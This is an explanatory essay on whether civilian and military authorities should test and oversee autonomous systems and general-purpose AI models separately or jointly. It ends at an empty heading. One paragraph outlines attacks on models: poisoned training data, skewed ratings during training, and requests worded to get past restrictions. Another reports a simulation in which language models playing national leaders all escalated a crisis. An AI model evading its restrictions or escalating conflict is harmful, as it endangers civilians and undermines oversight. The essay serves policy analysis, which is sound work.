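# Civil and military testing of autonomous systems, and what it implies for the oversight of general AI

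## Dual use, autonomy and the purposes of testing

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, senses its surroundings and chooses its actions without step-by-step human control. Examples include self-driving cars, survey drones that fly their own routes, and air-defence batteries that track and shoot down rockets. Armed forces and civilian firms buy many of the same sensors, processors and navigation software for these machines, and sometimes the same machines. Governments have therefore had to decide who should test such a system, against what standard, and whether findings for military users should count for civilian ones, and vice versa. In 2026 the same decision came up for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can do many tasks and which firms build into many products.

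### What "dual use" means

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which governs exports, defines dual-use items as those "which can be used for both civil and military purposes", including software and technical know-how as well as goods. The definition also covers anything that could help someone design, make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them. It depends on what an item can do, not on what its maker intended or who first buys it.

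A definition this wide covers far more than any government wants to license, so the licensing duty applies mainly to items on a list. The list's headings include electronics, sensors and lasers, and navigation and avionics, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual use export controls*. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) treat almost all technology as dual use to some degree and use two measures of how the degree varies. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military version of a technology from a civilian one, and integration is how widely the technology has spread through both the civilian economy and the armed forces. Many military drones look just like civilian ones, whereas a battleship looks nothing like a cargo vessel. Distinguishability also depends on whether the two versions share a development and production process,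 whether armed forces deploy theirs in recognisable ways, and how fast someone could convert one into the other.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies and found that states had almost never agreed on arms control for those, such as drones and cyber weapons, whose military and civilian versions were hard to tell apart and which were highly integrated into both sectors. Their study concerns treaties between rivals rather than domestic safety inspection, but part of the difficulty probably carries over, since an inspector who cannot tell which version is being tested cannot tell which rules apply.

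"Dual use" has more than one meaning, and the meanings get mixed up. It can refer to one item with two uses, such as a quadcopter that can film a wedding or a trench, or to one technology behind two clearly different products. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* (Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens, 2026) gives the example of the cavity magnetron, which amplified radar signals in the Second World War and now heats food in microwave ovens.

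In biology, "dual use" usually means beneficial research that someone could misuse. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, applies the term in its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* to work that is meant to bring a clear benefit but that others could easily turn to harm, such as experiments on what makes a pathogen more infectious. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* traces this usage to an influential American report of 2004, after which security policy focused less on the spread of equipment and more on research itself. The US government has since moved away from the term. In July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it replaced its policy on "dual use research of concern" with one whose title omits "dual use".

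Much writing on AI uses "dual use" as biologists do. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found no standard definition of a dual-use AI capability and borrowed one from a 2023 US executive order, which covered high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Examples included helping non-experts to make biological weapons and automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. A model that no military uses could meet that definition, while one that an army uses to schedule lorry repairs could fall outside it. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens object to treating "military" and "harmful" as the same thing, and they mention a quantum-based brain scanner for service personnel exposed to blasts. The civil-military meaning is the useful one for deciding which authority should oversee a system, and it does not imply a moral judgement.

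### Movement in both directions

The best-known military project with a civilian result is a series of races run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon. DARPA wanted vehicles that could take over dangerous work such as supply convoys. On 13 March 2004 it sent 15 driverless vehicles from Barstow, California, on a 142-mile desert course and offered $1 million to the first team to finish within ten hours. None finished, and the best vehicle covered 7.5 miles (DARPA, 2014). A second race in 2005 drew 195 teams. Five vehicles completed the 132-mile course, and Stanford University's entry, a Volkswagen called Stanley, won $2 million with a time of 6 hours and 53 minutes.

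DARPA held its 2007 Urban Challenge at a former Air Force base, where the vehicles had to merge, park and cross junctions among moving traffic. DARPA calls it the first time autonomous vehicles dealt with both manned and unmanned traffic in an urban environment. Six of the 11 teams finished. Scores depended partly on how well the vehicles followed California's driving rules, so a defence agency was already assessing civilian road behaviour.

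In Smithsonian magazine's *How a Blue SUV Named Stanley Revolutionized Driverless Car Technology*, Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, calls the 2005 race "the birth moment of the modern self-driving car". Thrun is not a neutral witness, but participants' later careers support his claim. Stanford's software lead went on to Waymo, Google's self-driving company, and New Equipment Digest also traces Aurora, Argo, Nuro and Zoox back to the contests. R&D World reported that, twenty years after Stanley's win, autonomous vehicles were driving on city streets from Austin and San Francisco to Shanghai. DARPA admits that it is not easy to quantify how much of this the prize money caused. Technology has since moved from commercial to military use as well. DARPA's RACER programme, which works on off-road driving without maps, draws on technology that matured in the commercial sector.

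Ukraine is the usual example of civilian products being used in war. Soldiers there fly quadcopters, sold to photographers and hobbyists, to find targets and drop small explosives. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) points to the extensive use of commercial drones with AI-supported functions in that war, and to a commercial facial recognition service that helped to identify combatants. It calls such products "crossover" technology and says they appeal because they are often cheap, easy to adopt and readily available. The quadcopters could go on sale without a defence ministry commissioning them or a military test organisation approving them.

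It is harder to say how often knowledge passes between civil and military work. In *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022) searched European patents from 2008 to mid-2018 for citations between AI and weaponry. Among 2,438 citations, they found none that linked the two patent classes. The search could have missed many transfers, because defence firms keep many inventions secret and a patent class does not show who later buys the product. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that knowledge from civilian AI routinely passed into weapons in those years.

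Some projects are meant for civil and military use from the start. STEADFAST, a Dutch research project, develops teams of humans and drone swarms for both soldiers and first responders. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study from inside the project, Longo (2026) warns that data and categories move between the two uses along with the hardware. Software that picks out vulnerable people for rescuers to reach might later pick out people whose behaviour looks suspicious.

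### What a test can establish

Civil authorities mainly want to know whether a machine is safe for the people in it and around it. For all but the smallest and lowest-risk aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency compare a design with published safety standards and formally certify it if it meets them. For road vehicles, European authorities approve each type before it goes on sale, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal standards and the regulator can order a recall later. Both aviation and road authorities largely leave it to the buyer to judge how well the product does its job.

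Armed forces have their own airworthiness bodies, such as Britain's Military Aviation Authority, which assess the safety of military aircraft and can weigh it against military need. Separate military organisations check whether a system does its job. This work is called test and evaluation, and in the United States it has two main parts. Developmental testers compare a system with its specification. Operational testers have ordinary troops attempt a mission with it under realistic conditions, which may include enemy radio jamming. A drone could meet every flight-safety requirement but fail operational testing because it gets lost without a satellite signal, while a drone that performs its mission very well could still endanger people living under its route.

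The same test range can serve several of these purposes. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, the laboratory has tested drones for federal missions and commercial needs for nearly 30 years on an 890-square-mile range, where its staff can deliberately crowd or contest the radio links. A regulator and an army might both want the records of the same flight but look for different things in them.

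Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a guide to these legal reviews in 2006. The guide, excerpted in the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, extends the duty to off-the-shelf purchases and to existing weapons modified to change their function, which would cover a shop-bought quadcopter fitted with a grenade. Reviewers must consider how a weapon is expected to be used as well as its design, so it may pass for one use and fail for another, but they need not foresee every possible misuse.

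It is less settled which software Article 36 covers. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, interprets a "means" of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. On that reading, a review is required for Israel's Lavender system, which marks suspected militants as potential targets for human analysts to check, but not for software that only maps terrain. By the same reasoning, a language model that an army buys for paperwork would not need a review until someone used it for target lists. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Its reviews cover only the narrower category of weapons and weapon systems.

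An Article 36 review is also hard for anyone outside the armed forces to rely on. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, yet Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. The reviewer may be a standing committee, a single official, or even a commander with a legal adviser. States tend to keep the results secret, so a civilian regulator usually can't read them.

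### Why autonomy is harder to test

An engineer can hang weights on a crane until it bends, and the result will roughly hold for other cranes built from the same drawings. Testing an autonomous system reveals less, because its behaviour comes from software, often software that nobody wrote line by line. Stanley's engineers trained its vision system to recognise drivable ground instead of programming a definition of a drivable road. One of them told Smithsonian magazine that they drove the car by hand, used its laser sensors to establish which ground was drivable, and trained the vision system to find similar ground farther ahead. Stanley won a race, but training it this way does not provide an explanation of each decision. Buchan argues that a weapon might separate combatants from civilians accurately in repeated trials, but that without a technical account of why, the record may be "more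 luck than judgement".

Results also depend on operating conditions, meaning the weather, terrain, traffic, signals and adversaries for which the designers built and tested the system. *Stanley* won the 2005 desert race without having to deal with another moving vehicle. According to *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, its rival from Carnegie Mellon University was at a standstill when *Stanley* overtook it. The win was therefore no evidence that *Stanley* could handle traffic, and DARPA had to hold another contest to test driving in traffic. In war, adversaries also try to make the system fail. Buchan gives the example of an attacker who alters the look of a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport.

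Users can reduce the problem by narrowing the conditions of use. The ICRC (2026) observes that forces already use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It warns that these constraints are loosening. If that continues, trials at sea or on an empty range will be weaker evidence of how the weapons perform where they are used.

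A manufacturer can change the behaviour of every machine it has sold with a software update, and a system that learns in service can change without one. Buchan would require a new legal review only after a material change. Modifying software that guards a state's own networks so that it pursues attackers onto theirs would count, but reducing a drone's weight to save fuel would not. Australia's defence department, by contrast, intends to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including service. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) uses cyber weapons, which also evolve, as a guide to when AI tools that keep learning should be reviewed. Buchan's rule would mean less work for reviewers, but it depends on someone recognising a material change when it happens, which may itself require a test when the behaviour is learned.

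### How a general-purpose model differs

A tester can work out roughly what people might do with a drone, however adaptable, from how much it can lift and how long it can fly. A general-purpose model gives a tester no fixed purpose to start from. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), which applies Vaynman and Volpe's scheme to such models, rates their distinguishability as relatively low, though variable, because the same data, algorithms and computing power serve civilian and military ends. Converting a model from one use to the other can be as quick as typing a different instruction. Whether it does its job therefore has no single answer, and nobody can list every condition in which it will operate. The contrast with drones has limits, because an army that builds a model into a targeting system still has engineering to do, and testers can examine the finished system for that one use.

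A model can also reach its users without a physical shipment that inspectors could examine. European export law already treats sending software abroad electronically, or making it available electronically to people outside the Union, as an export. Many customers, however, never receive the software. They send requests to a model on the developer's servers and get answers back, so a hospital and an air force on different continents can use the same model at the same time. Unlike most drone makers, the developer can change or withdraw the service for everyone at once, including customers whose purposes it does not know.

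Should governments keep military uses apart from civilian safety oversight, and can they? Civilian safety oversight consists of the rules, tests and inspections that non-military authorities use to protect the public from harm by a product or model. A government may have sound reasons, such as secrecy, to keep its armed forces outside that system, but military and civilian uses may still share the same machine, software or evidence.

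## The case for keeping civil and military oversight apart

Some advocates of separate oversight argue for separation by law. Under this approach, armed forces could buy any technology, including technology that civilians also use, and the military would check it without answering to a civilian regulator. Others argue for separation by construction, meaning that armed forces should stop using commercial general-purpose models and rely on their own models, data and suppliers.

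### Separation by law

The European Union's AI Act, which sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose to the public, excludes military, defence and national security uses. *Recital 24*, a passage of the Act's preamble republished by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the lawmakers' reasons. The first is that national security is the "sole responsibility of Member States" under the Union's founding treaty, so on this view the EU has no authority to inspect the software in a French missile. This argument does not address who would inspect better. It is also weak in the United States, where the federal government runs both the armed forces and the main safety agencies.

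The lawmakers also argued that civilian product law is the wrong standard for the use of force, and called public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI used this way. Product safety law assumes that a product should hurt nobody, but weapons are meant to do harm. The law of armed conflict therefore covers different questions, such as whether an attacker can tell fighters from civilians and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain.

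The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, shows how far civil and military standards can differ. In the current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The department adds that this does not mean getting the risk as low as possible by never firing. A road regulator might accept a car that stops whenever it is unsure, but an air-defence battery that held fire whenever it was unsure would fail to stop incoming rockets.

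This argument is strongest for weapons. The EU exclusion also covers other military AI, including software that schedules repairs or translates documents. The law of armed conflict is of little use in testing such software, and a civilian standard might suit it well.

Secrecy is another reason to keep oversight separate. The Pentagon has to test weapons against realistic enemy countermeasures, and a record of which jamming signal defeats a drone would be valuable to an enemy. EU lawmakers referred more generally to the "specific nature and operational needs" of national security work. The need for secrecy is a good reason to withhold results from the public but a weaker reason to withhold them from every civilian official, since a government can give a safety inspector a security clearance.

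The last argument is that rules for civilian developers can slow military projects even when the law exempts the army. Greene (2024), in *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe*, a commentary on the website Encompass Europe, observes that advanced AI usually starts in commercial firms, not with defence contractors, and reaches armed forces later. Greene's example is Palantir, which refined its Artificial Intelligence Platform for military customers but drew on civilian systems such as ChatGPT. Greene argues that large laboratories can pay for compliance staff but smaller firms may not be able to, and that Europe will keep falling behind.

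Greene wants the European Commission to consult NATO before it writes more AI law. He also wants governments to work with companies on defence systems from first design to use in the field, partly because this would help in "circumventing the law's controls". He wrote before the Act took effect and gives no case of a delayed project, so the harm he describes is a forecast. His premise that military AI grows out of civilian products also creates a difficulty for his own side, because it means an exemption for armies cannot free them from civilian rules. A government that wanted to free them would have to loosen the rules for everyone.

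### How the Pentagon reviews its own weapons

Separating civil and military oversight by law depends on the armed forces having a serious oversight regime of their own. The United States has had one for autonomous weapons since 2012, when the Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to strike only targets an operator has selected.

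Designers of autonomous weapons must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. The weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, or else break off or request more input. Testers look for unexpected behaviour in developmental and operational trials. If the weapon uses AI, they also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly. After later software changes, they check that the critical safety features still work.

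Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials both before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, when they check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. The under secretary for acquisition joins them before fielding, when they should have evidence from testing under realistic conditions, a completed legal review, and a way of monitoring changes in how and where troops use the weapon.

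A previously approved weapon goes through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Buchan would similarly require a new legal review after a "material change", though the Pentagon specifies which changes might count.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attack by firing at objects rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises the waivers and the vagueness of key terms. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that "appropriate levels of human judgment" still has no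 clear definition.

Every official in this process works for the Defense Department. The members of the working group that advises the reviewers are federal employees or serving personnel who represent the department's own offices, including its lawyers and operational testers. No civilian safety agency has a seat. The Pentagon also kept quiet about its reviews of lethal autonomous weapons after the 2023 revision, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Three years later it still said little about them, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

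Even the directive's basic rule is easy to get wrong. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when troops use autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, had already called that requirement a myth. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) states that the policy requires senior approval for some autonomous weapons but does not require a human in the loop, and the directive's text confirms this. An outsider who relied on the department's assurances would have misunderstood its main safeguard.

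On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. In June Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon to question whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger accidents in hastily fielded systems. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December there was no public sign of a new version.

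On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing reviews into law, require a record of how each weapon selects targets, and set up a repository of failures and near misses. The House committee's version defers more to the Pentagon. Liang also reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut its operational test office by two-thirds, although the Senate bill would rely on that office to check that autonomous weapons work.

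The White House does not want complete separation either. The same memorandum orders a new policy for AI in national security systems that should "maximize consistency" with the rules for other federal agencies, to the extent appropriate.

### Exempt systems that return to civilian life

The main objection to separation by law is that military systems sometimes move into civilian use. Besliu (2026) raises this objection in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, as European governments put more money into defence technology. An army might develop drone software for finding people in ruined buildings and later pass it to a fire brigade. If civilian rules never applied during development, no one would have been required to test the software for the conditions in which firefighters would use it.

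EU lawmakers anticipated that military AI systems might be used for other purposes. Under Recital 24 of the AI Act, such a system comes within the Act as soon as this happens, even temporarily. Other purposes include humanitarian work and policing. Whoever puts the system to the new use must make sure it complies. The Act also covers systems sold for both military and civilian purposes from the start, although armed forces remain free to use them outside the Act.

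This is a sound answer in principle, and it means that the exemption depends on how a system is used rather than on the system itself. But it leaves the work to the new user, who may be the party least able to do it. The fire brigade would probably not have the training data or the test records, and the army might refuse to release them. The brigade could pay for new tests or do without the software, in which case separation would cause delay and duplicated work but would not reduce safety. That depends on someone noticing that the system has a new user, and a regulator is more likely to notice the transfer of a surplus armoured vehicle than software moving from one public agency to another.

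### Separation by construction

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) starts from the premise that a separate inspector does not help much if the technology itself is unsuitable. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, and Meredith Whittaker works at Signal, the messaging service. They discuss "foundation models", their term for general-purpose AI models, and conclude that it "may be necessary to insulate" military AI systems and personal data from commercial ones.

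Khlaaf and colleagues first argue that policymakers have focused on the wrong uses of AI. Debate about AI's dangers had concentrated on whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 2023 US executive order on AI accordingly required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no model had reached the general threshold when they made this argument, so the order did not cover the models that armed forces were already using. Developers have since trained much larger models, but a threshold of this kind would still not cover a small model that picks targets.

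Khlaaf and colleagues would rather focus on intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, where AI already affects who lives and dies. Israel's Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy systems used personal information to help select targets in Gaza. None of the three is a general-purpose model, but Khlaaf and colleagues treat them as a precedent for acting on error-prone predictions about people, and they see commercial models moving toward the same use. Primer Technologies, an American contractor, has advertised a platform that writes targeting reports from openly available sources, which are known for misinformation.

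Khlaaf and colleagues' next argument concerns personal data. Companies train general-purpose models on information about ordinary people, scraped from the web or bought from data brokers. The same data that helps an advertiser can help an enemy find someone. An attacker can recover some of this data by querying a model and studying its answers, without having a copy of it. Methods for making a model "unlearn" a person's record can even make that record easier to reconstruct. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that no existing technique reliably keeps personal data in these models from being used for military surveillance and targeting.

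They also discuss the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an adversary could interfere with a system. Someone can plant malicious text or images on web pages that developers are likely to collect for training. Workers who rate a model's answers during training can skew its behaviour by giving bad ratings, whether on purpose or by mistake. Once the model is in use, users can word requests so that it ignores its restrictions, and the same trick often works on many models. An army that fine-tunes a commercial model on its own data inherits these weaknesses, and an attacker may be able to get round any safeguards the army adds.

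Military engineers normally deal with such risks through traceability, which means documenting every component and development step to show that nobody has tampered with the result. They can do this for aircraft parts, but nobody can do it for a model trained on billions of web pages and the judgements of an unknown number of contract workers. Khlaaf and colleagues quote a US Navy chief information officer who said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

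Traceability is a stronger and more direct reason for separate military models than personal data is. An adversary can query a public model whether or not the Pentagon uses the same one, so the personal data argument is a reason to clean up commercial training data. The evidence for the traceability argument is other researchers' demonstrations that the attacks are feasible, and Khlaaf and colleagues do not point to a known attack on a model in military service. Evidence of feasibility may be enough for a weapon, since an enemy has a strong motive to attack and a flaw could stay hidden until a war.

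They are cautious about the remedy, asking governments to assess whether armed forces can build such models without commercial foundations and whether the results would be more accurate or secure. They concede that a military-only model would still make the errors typical of these systems, and that outsiders who could see its answers might still extract data from it.

### The cost of giving up commercial models

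One objection is that an army with its own models would have worse ones. The White House takes this view. In its June memorandum, it tells agencies to give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay" and to close the gap between what those staff can use and what the public can buy. It allows agencies to develop their own AI where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, but treats this as the exception. Greene's account of where advanced AI comes from supports the objection, because a defence ministry starting from nothing would have to compete with the leading firms.

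*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that only the private sector can build the software the US military needs to coordinate large numbers of drones. But it says the government should own that software, so that a company's chief executive cannot take it away.

The cost of a separate model is an open question, and Khlaaf and colleagues offer no estimate. Money may not be the main obstacle for the United States. CSIS reports that the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for fiscal year 2027 for a single group working on autonomous warfare. Smaller countries could not spend that much. Even a large budget would not guarantee that a ministry could hire the right people or keep up with commercial releases.

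Many military tasks do not need a leading general-purpose model. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's forces use models with millions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. These models are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. They run on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than a high-end data-centre chip, and Ukraine deploys them at scale. The paper also describes a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. It criticises export rules based on computing power and does not call for separate military models. Still, its examples show that an army can get useful targeting software from a small model trained on data the army has chosen, and such data is much easier to trace than the contents of the web.

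The reply does not cover broad tasks, because a small model that recognises tanks cannot summarise thousands of intelligence reports or write code. American forces have used large commercial models for such work, and NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Building separate military models therefore looks practical for narrow targeting tasks but difficult for broad analytical ones. Yet a general-purpose model is also hardest to trace when it is used for those broad tasks.

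American officials also worry about dependence on a supplier, one of the concerns behind the proposal. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, the White House told agencies to ensure that no company could disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that troops rely on. It prefers to do this through a contract clause. Officials can use such a clause to govern a supplier's conduct, but not to find out what is in the training data.

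### Whether armed forces test AI well enough

The two camps agree that civil and military systems should be separate but disagree about the quality of military testing today. Anyone who wants to exempt armed forces from civilian oversight has to believe that they test AI adequately themselves, or soon will. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the coming revision of Directive 3000.09, because he trusted the military to put reliability first. That trust has some basis, since soldiers suffer when their weapons fail, but the military's incentive to prevent failures is weaker when the people at risk are civilians on the other side.

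Khlaaf and colleagues consider the testing inadequate because promoters of military AI seldom test it against a specific, falsifiable claim, which is the usual practice for safety-critical systems. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect military systems to have the same weaknesses as any other AI, and judge current safety methods insufficient for the most advanced models in military use. They cite an experiment in which five commercial language models played national leaders in a simulated crisis. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly. The simulation is weak evidence of what a model would do in a real headquarters, where officers would read its output, but it shows a type of failure that a test of factual accuracy would miss.

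The American rules also have a gap, because Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber tools or any system that is not a weapon. It would probably not cover a language model that sorts intelligence for a targeting team. CSIS argues that the Pentagon still thinks of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition. It wants the definition to include the software that chooses targets and assigns drones to them, because that software may soon make the decision that matters. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's own National Defense University, also calls the directive's scope and depth insufficient for current AI.

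According to the Institute for Law & AI, Congress's defence act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it already uses. The White House's June memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for national security AI. Both orders suggest that general-purpose models entered service before there was an agreed way to test them. The American record therefore supports legal separation more strongly for weapons, which have had detailed rules since 2012, than for general-purpose models.

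A separate military model would still need those tests. Early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because their data was out of date. A military-only model using that data could have made the same mistake. To find the problem, testers would have had to examine the data and the targeting process as well as the model.

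## The case for shared standards and joint testing

Out-of-date records can cause errors in a hospital's software as easily as in an army's, and a model that invents facts for a journalist may also invent them for an intelligence analyst. Because of this overlap, some people want civil and military authorities to share more of their oversight. Their proposals include two that a government could adopt separately. Some want a common baseline, under which a military system must meet at least the civilian safety standard and then further requirements for war. Others want civil and security agencies to test a general-purpose model jointly before its developer releases it.

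### A common safety baseline

Britain's armed forces already comply by default with all health, safety and environmental law that applies to them inside the United Kingdom, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *SofS HSE in Defence Policy Statement*. Where the law exempts them, the ministry promises results "at least as good as" the law requires, so far as is reasonably practicable. An exemption can therefore free a commander from a procedure but not from the duty to protect people. The ministry restated its commitment to civilian health and safety law in *JSP 815 Element 3* in September 2026. Because the policy covers accidents and pollution rather than harm to an enemy, it also avoids the objection that civilian safety law makes no sense for weapons.

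EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has a similar principle for military aircraft, "As civil as possible, as military as necessary", and sorts onboard equipment into civil, dual and military categories. Under this principle, a transport plane's autopilot could go through civil certification while a military authority assessed the plane's missile-warning system.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue from safety engineering that AI should be treated the same way. Defence and safety-critical systems must meet established limits on risk, they argue, and foundation models are "no exception". They are also two of the three researchers who suggested insulating military models from commercial ones. The two proposals are compatible, since separate models could still have to meet the same standard.

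Those limits go back to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr proposed that a nuclear plant's risk should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought engineers in a democracy should measure a risk and leave the public's representatives to decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now do both, because no legislature has decided how much risk from AI is tolerable.

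Once someone has set a limit, engineers can turn it into a target for one part of a machine. One common scale grades a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, by how often it may fail when needed. At the lowest grade it may fail between 1 and 10 times in 100, and at the highest between 1 and 10 times in 100,000. The developer then writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific job in a defined environment. If the evidence comes from independent trials that resemble real use, a tester needs about 30,000 of them without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000.

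Khlaaf and Myers West argue that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones, and vice versa. This is plausible because many suppliers sell to both markets and would rather work to one standard. If the argument is right, a lax military standard could eventually put civilians at risk even without any military system entering civilian use.

Civil-society groups made a more legal version of the argument while the EU was drafting its AI Act. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, which seven other organisations endorsed, described the Act as a set of "minimum common rules and safeguards". It called the requirements "very basic", since they mostly ensure that a system is accurate, robust and secure and works as specified. An intelligence service would presumably want its software to meet them too. The center answered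 the claim that national security belongs to member states alone by citing the EU's Court of Justice, which had ruled that a government's appeal to national security does not by itself exempt it from EU law.

The center doubted that anyone could define in advance a technology used "exclusively" for national security. It cited Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group nominally developed for national security but that governments allegedly also used in ordinary police work, with human rights abuses around the world. It also asked whether facial recognition on a peacekeeping mission would count as military. EU lawmakers nevertheless excluded both military and national security uses from the final Act. The center had itself accepted a narrow exclusion for military operations, so its baseline would have covered intelligence agencies but not most weapons.

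### Too low for war, or too high for an emergency

A civilian standard leaves out much of what matters in combat, so it would be dangerous for an army to treat a civilian certificate as proof of readiness. Supporters of a shared baseline reply that it is a minimum, and that armed forces should add their own requirements.

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) shows what those additions might be. Browne, of the US Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, write about AI built for narrow combat tasks. They would have testers try to fool a system with hostile inputs and check that it respects no-strike zones and ceasefires. Training data should match the place of use, since a vision system trained mostly on desert may struggle in jungle. Operators also have to know when to distrust the system. The framework extends the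 Pentagon's existing scale of technical maturity rather than a civilian standard, but most of it could be added to one.

Proponents of shared testing standards concede that an AI system may need thousands of simulated missions before anyone has good statistical grounds to trust it, which costs money and delays deployment. They consider the delay worthwhile because a failure in combat could do so much harm. A commander who is losing a war might disagree, since soldiers flying hobby quadcopters over a trench would gain little from a certificate that arrived a year later.

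Light drones show that a safety standard need not demand the same paperwork from everyone. NATO (2014) decided that traditional, detailed airworthiness codes would not suit such varied and often simple aircraft. Its standard for them asked for "no more than the minimum amount of certification evidence" needed to show acceptable safety, but still required designers to address every feature that could endanger people. *EASA’s “Open” Category for Military UAS* warns that NATO's airworthiness standards might still be too severe for off-the-shelf drones of up to 25 kilograms, and examines whether armed forces could use the EU's newer civil rules instead. The civilian standard was lighter in this case, so requiring armed forces to meet at least that standard would not have delayed anyone.

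A baseline could include a waiver for real emergencies, like the one in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, preferably with an end date and a record of which tests the army skipped. Waivers are risky because an army at war can call almost anything urgent.

Armed forces may also disagree with civilians about how much risk is acceptable. Starr observed that military organisations give more weight to the survival of the whole than to harm to each individual, whereas democratic governments weigh both. Khlaaf and Myers West take this as a warning about letting military priorities set the limits for AI. A supporter of separate oversight could answer that an army sometimes has to accept risks to its own soldiers that no civilian employer could. If elected officials accepted this argument and set a different limit for wartime, civil and military authorities would still use the same method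 to assess risk.

The baseline is harder to apply to general-purpose models than to drones. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves insist that nobody can assess safety "in the abstract". Aviation authorities do not certify vehicles in general, and by the same logic a regulator could certify the safety of a triage tool or a targeting aid built on a language model, but not of the model itself. The European center's milder requirements have the same problem, because a model can be accurate only at a particular task. Security is a partial exception, since a hospital and an air force that share a model would both suffer if someone had tampered with it.

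### Joint testing before release

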